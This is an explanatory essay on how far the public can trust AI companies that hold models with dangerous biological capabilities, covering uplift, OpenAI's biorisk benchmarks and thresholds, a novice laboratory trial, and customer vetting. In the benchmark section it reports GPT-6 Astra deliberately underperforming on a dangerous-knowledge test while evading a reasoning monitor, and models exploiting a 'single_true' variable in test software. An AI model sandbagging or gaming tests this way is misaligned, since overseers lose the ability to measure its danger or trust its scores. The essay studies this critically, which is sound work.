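# Trusting private companies with AI models that have dangerous biological capabilities

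## What the public is asked to take on trust

Several companies sell access to AI models that can do advanced work in biology, such as planning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and designing proteins. Researchers use these models to look for medicines and vaccines. The same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon, so the companies restrict who may use the most capable versions, and for what. A company largely writes these restrictions itself, applies them, and reports on how well they work. The people who would fall ill if the restrictions failed are not its customers and have few ways to check whether the restrictions work. Why should those people trust the company, and how could anyone outside it find out whether it deserves their trust?

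### Dual use, uplift and weights

Biologists call research dual use when it has both beneficial and harmful applications that are hard to tell apart. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people from. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that refused everything dangerous would therefore be of little use to medicine. But a request for help with growing a virus may read much the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone pretending to work in one, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity.

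Uplift is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with a model than with other available means, which in most studies means an internet connection. A model can answer difficult virology questions and still give no uplift if a search engine would have helped as much. Uplift also depends on the user. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States already have substantial capabilities and may gain relatively little, though a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms. The researchers conclude that the evidence so far shows some uplift, mainly in work at a computer and much less at the laboratory bench.

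Companies increasingly acknowledge that their models may be dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several large developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By August 2026, Anthropic was saying outright that its Fable 5 model could significantly help a malicious actor. Such an admission is easier to believe than a reassurance because it doesn't obviously benefit the company, but it rests on the same kind of in-house testing.

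The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. As long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, every request passes through any filters the developer has put in place. Some developers publish their weights, and Bengio and colleagues point out that users can then remove the safeguards. Someone who stole a copy could do the same.

### Three kinds of model

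Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design molecules. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Researchers used it and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has published the equivalent for a new human pathogen. They also describe a drug discovery model that normally searches for molecules of low toxicity. Researchers reversed that setting and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

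*Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a dataset of 480 of these tools, and Chan and colleagues cite a broader count of 1,107 in 76 countries. Many are free to download, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. A developer's good character no longer protects anyone once its tool is in circulation. Trust in a company matters for the tools it keeps back, such as Google DeepMind's protein designer AlphaProteo, which is open only to selected researchers.

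A life-sciences model is a language model trained for professional biology, or given looser restrictions for that work. It answers in ordinary prose, reads papers and plans experiments. One example is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers to organisations that pass its review.

The remaining kind is a general model, able to write code or draft contracts, with its biology restrictions lifted for certain users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. So the public model has the dangerous abilities too, and the safeguards keep ordinary users from reaching them.

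In practice these kinds overlap, because general models can now operate specialised design tools on a user's behalf. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the tools easier for people without training to use, but they say it is still unclear how much that adds to the risk.

### One company in every role

The company that develops a model with dangerous biological capabilities also measures how dangerous the model is. It sets the capability threshold, the level of measured or suspected ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. It also chooses the customers, reads the logs of what they do, and earns the revenue.

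For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5, judged the biological risk serious, and launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It used a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Blocked questions went to a weaker model instead. Some weeks later, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the firm, retrained it, tested the result, and announced that the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%. Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Each of these steps may have been right, but Anthropic itself decided that the old rules were too strict, wrote the new ones, and measured how well they worked.

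Companies restrict access to these models as a precaution, but they also charge for it, so each customer they approve is a source of income as well as a possible source of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices for the restricted model starting at $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns. OpenAI set published prices for its life-sciences model to take effect in October 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

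The company has a conflict of interest because it pays for caution while most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call this kind of effect on outsiders an externality. Bengio and colleagues also point to competition, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may fall behind one that does not. The conflict exists even when a company acts in good faith, because test results in this field are often ambiguous and the company gains more from interpreting them in a way that permits a launch.

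The companies have made some cautious decisions. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for new models without definitive evidence that the models had reached the threshold for dangerous capability. Anthropic later blocked nearly all biology in Fable 5, which annoyed legitimate users, as it had expected. But the block also let the company release the model weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise filter, so the decision was less of a sacrifice than it might seem. Outsiders can see both prudence and commercial sense in it, but cannot easily tell which mattered more.

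Bengio and colleagues find that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Publishing everything would not provide one, and detailed results of a weapons-related test could help an attacker. Researchers who run certain studies also risk breaking national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, but they think outsiders are right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. They add that financial statements, food and consumer goods all get more rigorous independent scrutiny than AI does. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI models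 and would gain from more demand for such assessments, but the comparison with other industries does not depend on their motives.

### Five claims

A company that keeps such a model and lets selected customers use it is asking everyone else to accept five claims:

1. It has measured the danger correctly.
2. Only suitable customers get access.
3. It stops misuse, or at least detects it.
4. Nobody can steal the model, and nobody inside the company misuses it.
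5. All of this will continue when it becomes costly.

The claims depend on one another. A company that underestimates its model's capabilities may never switch on the safeguards it has promised. Vetted customers get looser filters, so a mistake in vetting removes some of the blocking for someone who should face it. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate danger because insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring altogether. Theft of the model's weights would defeat both customer vetting and misuse safeguards, because the company cannot recall a stolen copy.

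Anyone with an account can test whether a public model answers forbidden questions, but only the company can see its logs, the applications it turned down and the state of its security. Even the company may not see some failures, because a dangerous exchange that a classifier misses looks like an ordinary conversation in the log. The claim about the future is even harder to check, because it concerns how a firm will behave under pressures it may not have faced yet.

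The following sections test these claims by examining what evidence each safeguard produces, who can check that evidence, and what happens if the company's claim is false.

### Trust, trustworthiness and accountability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks we should aim to trust only people and institutions that are trustworthy. She considers building trust, which companies and governments often speak of doing for AI, the wrong aim. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she recalls the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings and were ruined. Trustworthiness is a quality of a person or institution, and trust is other people's response to it, so people should judge whether someone is trustworthy before trusting them. For O'Neill, this means judging whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain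 schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

On this view, whether an AI company is trustworthy is too broad a question. A firm might be very good at computer security but poor at judging customers. Measuring a model's danger mostly takes competence, reporting an unwelcome result takes honesty, and paying for careful monitoring year after year, even when no attack occurs, takes reliability.

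A company's good intentions bear on its honesty, but they are no evidence that its classifier works, because a sincere company can be wrong about its own product. Intentions are also hard to judge. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill explains that untrustworthy people have to hide the fact, because a false promise that everyone can see through achieves nothing. A public commitment to safety is therefore to be expected from trustworthy and untrustworthy companies alike. Conduct that others can check is better evidence, especially when it would be awkward for a company with something to hide. O'Neill gives the example of the shop where she buys socks, which takes them back without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, and she counts that as very good evidence. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be opening its records to people who are free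 to publish what they find.

Checking never removes the need for trust completely, because someone has to trust the auditors and inspectors. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) doubts that the question of who guards the guardians has any complete answer. She is also sceptical of heavy accountability requirements. Schools and hospitals judged by performance indicators learn to work towards the indicators, and a midwife once told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. O'Neill sometimes supports the point by noting that reported trust fell while such systems grew, but this is weak evidence, since elsewhere she finds little sign of a decline in the polls and thinks polls are a bad guide anyway. Her complaint about indicators doesn't depend on that evidence, and it also applies to AI, because a company can do well on a standard test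 or checklist that doesn't cover the actual danger.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which concerns the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because, without it, an account is only information that the actor chose to give.

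Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. An AI company publishes a system card to report the tests it ran on a model and the safeguards it applied. Even a long, candid and useful system card provides only transparency if the company decides what goes into it and no reader has the standing to demand an answer.

An outside tester with no legal powers can help hold an AI company to account, as long as someone with power over the company acts on the results, such as a large customer, a court, or a government that can withdraw a licence. National audit offices work in a similar way. They usually cannot enforce their own findings, but they expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

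## How a company measures whether its model is dangerous

Before a company can decide how closely to guard a model, it has to find out what the model can do. Most developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. The company compares the scores with cutoffs it has chosen, then decides whether the model has reached one of its capability thresholds.

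OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two relevant thresholds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person.

### Six tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5

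OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June 2026 version of its life-sciences model, by training its general model GPT-5.5 further in biology. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on vetting customers instead. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the results of six tests for dangerous abilities.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's line |
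|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 36.4% | 37.3% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix an error in an unpublished procedure | 53.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on making a biological threat | 81.1% | 78.3% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick out every true statement about a virology experiment | 51.2% | 53.7% | 31% |
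| Protein binding | Tell a working protein design from four failures | 3.1% | 0.4% | 50% |
| DNA design | Beat a free program at designing DNA | 13.6% | 13.8% | 80% |

The June card gives lines only for protein binding and DNA design. The other four come from OpenAI's July card for its GPT-5.6 models, which took the same tests.

Those four tests concern practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI thinks acquiring it is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Much of it is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. ProtocolQA adapts 108 questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each describes a common procedure that contains a serious mistake, gives the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used, altered any that came from publications, and wrote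 three questions on each. OpenAI wrote the biorisk questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and intended the answers to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. The virology questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

OpenAI set the thresholds for these tests based on experts' scores. On the virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of the score that only the best fifth would exceed. It used the same rule for ProtocolQA, with 19 scientists, and TroubleshootingBench, with 12. For the biorisk questions, the threshold is the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is above three of the four thresholds, but its margin on the biorisk questions is about one percentage point, less than one question in a set of 60.

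OpenAI used the remaining tests, which concern design, to judge whether the model was Critical. In the protein test, the model must find the one protein that worked in the laboratory among five designed to attach to the same target. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, rates all five as likely to work, so a model that finds the right one must draw a distinction that the existing software does not. In the DNA test, the model designs sequences that should attract transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, and OpenAI compares these sequences with designs from Ledidi, a free program. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell far short of the threshold on both tests.

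OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High but not Critical, the same as GPT-5.5. It wrote that the new model had matched or beaten GPT-5.5 on every test but virology, but its own tables show the new model behind on three. The gaps are small (about one question out of 108 on ProtocolQA), so the mistake doesn't affect the rating.

### Where the lines come from

OpenAI based its 50% threshold for protein binding on the way errors compound, not on expert scores. A biological project has many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin it. If a project has ten steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.1%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. OpenAI therefore expects the danger to rise sharply only when each step is fairly likely to succeed, and it proposed 50% as the point at which to worry.

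The argument assumes that each step is tried only once, but someone who notices that a step has failed can repeat it. With up to three attempts at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and a ten-step project succeeds about 26% of the time. With up to five attempts, it succeeds about 73% of the time. These figures are too high, because attempts take time and materials and failures are not always obvious. But they show that the danger depends on how easily a person can check and repeat the work, which the test does not measure. Setting the threshold at 50% was also a judgement about how much caution to apply. The argument alone would allow a higher threshold, since a ten-step project with a 50% chance of success at each step nearly always fails if no step can be repeated.

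By July, after a survey of 20 independent experts, OpenAI had lowered the threshold for protein binding to 30% and raised the threshold for DNA design to 90%. The first change made a Critical finding easier to reach, and the second made it harder. Neither affected a ruling, because the best results OpenAI reported for any of its models were 7.6% for protein binding and 16.5% for DNA design.

In September OpenAI retired both tests. While reading transcripts of the protein test, it discovered that some interim versions of its models had inferred that only one protein in each set was real, helped by a variable name in the test software that contained the words "single_true". OpenAI had reported the scores as "pass@4", which normally means that one correct answer in four attempts counts as a success. A model that picked one protein at random on each attempt would succeed about 59% of the time,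 which is above both the old line and the new one, so the flaw could have caused a false alarm. It also makes the low scores harder to interpret, since random picks would have done much better than 3%. The models presumably lost marks for naming the wrong number of proteins as well as for naming the wrong ones.

In the DNA test, another AI model graded the answers and nobody tested the sequences in a laboratory, so a rising score might only mean that the newer model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

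To judge whether a model is Critical, OpenAI now uses four tests built on laboratory measurements, most of them unpublished. In one, the model predicts which variants of a virus's outer shell will assemble properly. In another, it ranks how well three newly found bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammals. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about three of the four thresholds, and admits that setting a threshold for these tasks is difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored below all four thresholds. It came closest on the viral shell test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes the same four tests.

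None of these four tests measures whether a model could complete the engineering process without a person, which is the other way to reach Critical. OpenAI has started to examine this with an exercise, described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, operating the instruments and recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. It rated the GPT-6.2 models High in biology when it launched them in November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability in its own tests.

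Outsiders contributed to most of this work by writing questions, supplying data, taking the tests for comparison and advising on some of the thresholds. But OpenAI chose which tests counted and decided what the scores meant. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and the system card mentions no outside approval. Few readers could repeat the tests, because OpenAI keeps most of the questions private. It has good reason to do so, since published questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores.

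### Ranking biological design tools

A company cannot test a biological design tool with questions about laboratory troubleshooting, because the tool produces molecules or predictions instead of advice. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes such tools as "a different threat surface" from language models. The index named in that title, which Webster and colleagues published in 2025, comes from the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index assesses how useful each tool's abilities would be for misuse, how mature the tool is, and how easily people can get it.

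RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of 57 leading tools its highest rating, Red. Several of these can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The index rated another 15 Amber, meaning they need individual follow-up. It counts availability as part of the risk, so a modest tool that anyone can download may deserve more concern than a powerful one that its developer withholds. OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, describe only what a model can do, and the company deals with access afterwards through its safeguards.

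The index has the advantage that the tools' developers did not do the ranking. But outsiders would struggle to check it, because, as the *Dashboard* complains, the index does not identify the tools it assessed. Withholding the names of the Red tools would avoid directing attackers to them, but it also prevents customers and regulators from looking up a particular company's product. RAND considers existing assessments too static for a field that changes this quickly, because they describe the tools at one moment. It is building an observatory that will keep the ratings up to date, with summaries for the public and fuller assessments for trusted governments. Developers will also be able to rate their own tools with an online calculator, though RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

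Rating tools one at a time may miss part of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an association of AI developers, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project, from planning the experiment to running it on automated equipment. One of OpenAI's new tests already allows for the use of several tools. A language model has to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, and may consult several specialised biology models.

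### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A benchmark can test a model's knowledge, but measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups: 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

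Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and an introduction to using language models, but no instruction in biology. For each of five tasks, they got a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and had to work out the rest. The tasks were to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and measure RNA. Together, the tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

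Only four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of their users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also finished the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked.

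After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

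Records of what people did help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells and careful technique look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more skilful users might have got further.

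The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, so the industry had an interest in the outcome. But the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main question in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could complete a real project. But it may understate today's risk. The models were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems make far fewer errors in DNA sequences, one of the main weaknesses they saw. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also did not measure uplift for experts, which is part of OpenAI's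 definition of Critical. OpenAI counts earlier laboratory studies among its evidence for the High rating and accepts that further studies could change its conclusion.

### From benchmark scores to real risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, is mostly about how far current evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. A benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Estimating that risk would also require knowing how many people might attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials and do the work by hand, and whether they would notice when the model was wrong.

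Most participants in the novice trial failed, even though its organisers had chosen models for their strong scores on benchmarks that included ProtocolQA and a virology test. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, don't capture how hard it is for beginners to know what to ask and to recognise a bad answer. A high score may be a better guide to how much the model could help a trained biologist than to how much it could help a beginner.

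*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate how difficult each benchmark question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many questions no longer distinguish between strong models because they are too easy, but a group of harder ones still does. Recent models have improved mostly on those harder questions, which researchers think are more relevant to real risk. Benchmarks can therefore still show that a new model is more capable than the last one, even though they don't measure how many more people could build a weapon with it.

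Some critics of benchmarks worry that they understate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One case from chemistry cannot prove the point for biology, but the trial gives their argument some support. Experts had expected growing human cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA and producing a virus, however, proved harder than the experts expected.

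Developers respond to this uncertainty by taking precautions, as OpenAI did when it rated a model High in biology in July 2025. Applying strong safeguards too early inconveniences customers and loses the company some business, but applying them too late may contribute to a catastrophe. A benchmark result can therefore justify safeguards by making the danger plausible, without proving it, as when a model outscores most virologists at troubleshooting.

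In August 2026, Anthropic went further and admitted that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities the person "could not find anywhere else", and that it can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The trial does not contradict this, since Fable 5 is about a year newer than the models tested and the malicious actor might not be a novice. But Anthropic's announcement contains no scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the conclusion rests on benchmarks, laboratory work or expert opinion. If Anthropic is wrong, the main harm is to legitimate researchers whose questions it blocks.

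The reasoning is much riskier when a company concludes that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI treats its models as not Critical because they score below the lines on its design tests, and if that is a mistake, the stronger safeguards never take effect. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, more time or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed. It tries to correct for one cause of low scores, the model's refusals to answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the biorisk questions, below the 80% line, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. For the new design tests, OpenAI also uses a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse.

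OpenAI has no method for correcting a test score when a model performs badly on purpose. When it instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect the model underperforming covertly.

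A Critical rating also restricts a company's own work. GPT-6 Astra received one for its hacking abilities, so OpenAI had to apply safeguards even to its own staff's use of the model and pause internal work that did not comply. This gives the company a reason to hope that its biology scores stay below the Critical threshold. OpenAI accepted the rating in cybersecurity, which is some evidence that it would accept one in biology too, but the software exploits that led to that rating are much easier to verify than the ability to design a new pathogen.

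## Deciding which customers get access

A company that has rated its own model dangerous can still sell it to carefully chosen customers. Developers call this trusted access, and it gives vetted customers a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Vetting matters especially for GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI trained that model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats vetting as the primary safeguard.

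OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But this works only if the request looks malicious, and a careful attacker would ask about vaccine work instead. OpenAI also monitors customers for signs of misuse, but it doesn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time, as it does with its more widely available models. An applicant who fooled the reviewers could therefore get detailed help until someone noticed.

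### Who may use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for approved Enterprise customers in the United States. Amgen and Moderna were among the first companies to use it. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a later update, when the company also opened the model to organisations in other countries, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview and made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide.

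OpenAI judges applicants on three principles. An organisation must be doing legitimate research that benefits the public, it must oversee that research properly and have its own controls against misuse, and it must restrict the model to approved people working in a secure environment. These requirements are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment. OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for many of its biology tests, but none for judging whether a customer's governance is strong enough.

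OpenAI's current rules, in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, divide customers into two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, interpreting laboratory procedures and planning experiments. It uses the GPT-5.5 version of Rosalind, with additional safeguards. The Research tier is for frontier biology, and some of its customers can also use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers have to go through another review to move up to Research.

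### A vaccine company applies

Suppose that Larkfield Vaccines, an invented company with 40 employees, is developing a live vaccine against a respiratory virus. Its scientists have to grow the virus, weaken it, and make sure it stays weak. They need to know which mutations might make it dangerous again, which an attacker would also like to know. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's public model still blocks virology even after the company relaxed its filters, so Larkfield decides to apply for access to GPT-Rosalind.

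Someone with authority to represent the company submits the application. OpenAI asks this person to verify the organisation, describe its research and explain how it intends to use the model. Paying for an ordinary subscription does not count as approval.

OpenAI then checks that Larkfield is a real business and screens it for compliance problems. OpenAI says these checks help keep out applicants who are fraudulent or too hard to identify. They should catch someone who invents a vaccine company to get access. Larkfield would pass easily, since it has a registered address, staff and a record of research. But a genuine company with one dangerous employee would pass too, because the checks reveal little about what each employee intends to do.

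Reviewing purpose and governance is harder. OpenAI considers whether the applicant has a suitable mission, a credible use for the model, appropriate oversight of its research, and the ability to control who uses the model. Larkfield could send its biosafety committee's approval of the project and, if its virus is on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens, its registration with the Select Agent Program. A reviewer would still need to know some virology to judge whether the project requires the help Larkfield is asking for. For example, vaccine makers often adapt a virus to grow better in cells, which might alarm someone unfamiliar with the field. OpenAI mentions specialist review of suspicious activity by existing customers but does not describe the expertise of the people who assess applications.

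If OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator at Larkfield has to accept the terms and activate access. The approval covers particular products and workspaces (the shared accounts in which staff use the model), and access through OpenAI's programming interface needs separate approval. Larkfield may use the model only for internal work, so it cannot, for instance, build a public chatbot on GPT-Rosalind, which would let unvetted strangers use the model.

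Larkfield must then limit the model to staff with a legitimate need, and remove their access when that need ends. The Research tier requires approval for each user as well as the organisation, but much of the responsibility for choosing suitable people still falls on the customer. Simple mistakes could let the wrong people use the model. For example, OpenAI warns administrators that an employee whose access is turned off in one role may still have it through another.

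OpenAI's published rules for GPT-Rosalind set no expiry date for access. Instead, OpenAI tries to detect important changes in a customer's purpose, users or security. If Larkfield switched from its vaccine to work on a different virus, or was sold, OpenAI would have to notice the change or rely on Larkfield to report it. Requiring Larkfield to renew its access at fixed intervals would be more reliable, because OpenAI would check whether it still qualified even if nobody had noticed a change.

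OpenAI can narrow or revoke a customer's access, or first demand that the customer fix a security problem. Revoking access prevents further use of the model, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already written. If Larkfield's virologist had copied out a complete procedure before OpenAI closed the account, the revocation would come too late.

The process produces a file on each applicant, containing the applicant's evidence, the results of the checks and the decision. Outsiders can read the rules and the names of some well-known customers, but not the files. The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also does not give the number of applicants that OpenAI has approved, refused or later removed. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether the review is demanding or mostly a formality, although a high refusal rate would not prove that the vetting works. An independent tester could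 investigate by submitting fictitious applications and counting how many succeed.

### Government and biodefence users

OpenAI has a separate route for some government bodies working on public health, biosafety and biodefence, which do not have to pass the checks on businesses. This makes sense as far as identity is concerned, because OpenAI can confirm that a national laboratory exists without using a company register.

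Alongside this route, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme for organisations that develop defences against biological threats. OpenAI pays for their access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them get started. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops software that checks orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. The programme is open to qualifying academic, non-profit and commercial teams from any country.

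OpenAI argues that the people who prevent and respond to outbreaks should benefit more from AI than attackers do. The argument is strongest for work like Fourth Eon's, which would make an attack harder even if the attacker also had a good model. It also applies to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), another user of GPT-Rosalind, which wants to develop vaccines against new epidemics faster.

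In other cases, defence is harder to separate from offence. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a system for screening modified enzymes, which is meant both for developing treatments and for characterising emerging biological threats. To characterise a threat, researchers may need to learn how it causes harm, and an attacker could use the results. A defensive mission is a good reason to give a laboratory access, but the laboratory needs at least as much supervision as a vaccine company.

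OpenAI also has to decide which governments to trust, because it has offered access to "select U.S. government and allied partners". Governments normally make this kind of judgement through export controls and security agreements, but OpenAI is a private company making it for its own product. An official in a country that OpenAI turns away might reasonably ask why the company considers another state's biodefence programme safer.

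### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic restricts the use of its public models for biology and lifts some of the restrictions for approved professionals. In August 2026, it said it was working with the US government on an access programme for the life sciences and had enrolled the first participants. On 17 September, it launched the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has two kinds of access grant, Standard and High-risk. The US government helps limit High-risk use of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model.

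Participants get Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development. Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place, so approval for biology does not also unlock help with hacking. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, so Larkfield might have had access if it was based in Boston, but not if it was based in Nairobi. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more organisations, including some abroad, as quickly as possible.

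With the government involved, Anthropic does not make every decision alone. Officials may also know things that a company does not, such as whether an applicant has links to a foreign weapons programme. But this only partly solves the problem of trust. The US government has its own interests, including the success of American companies, and a foreign laboratory has little influence over that government. Outsiders would need to know how often officials have objected to an applicant, and whether Anthropic can overrule them.

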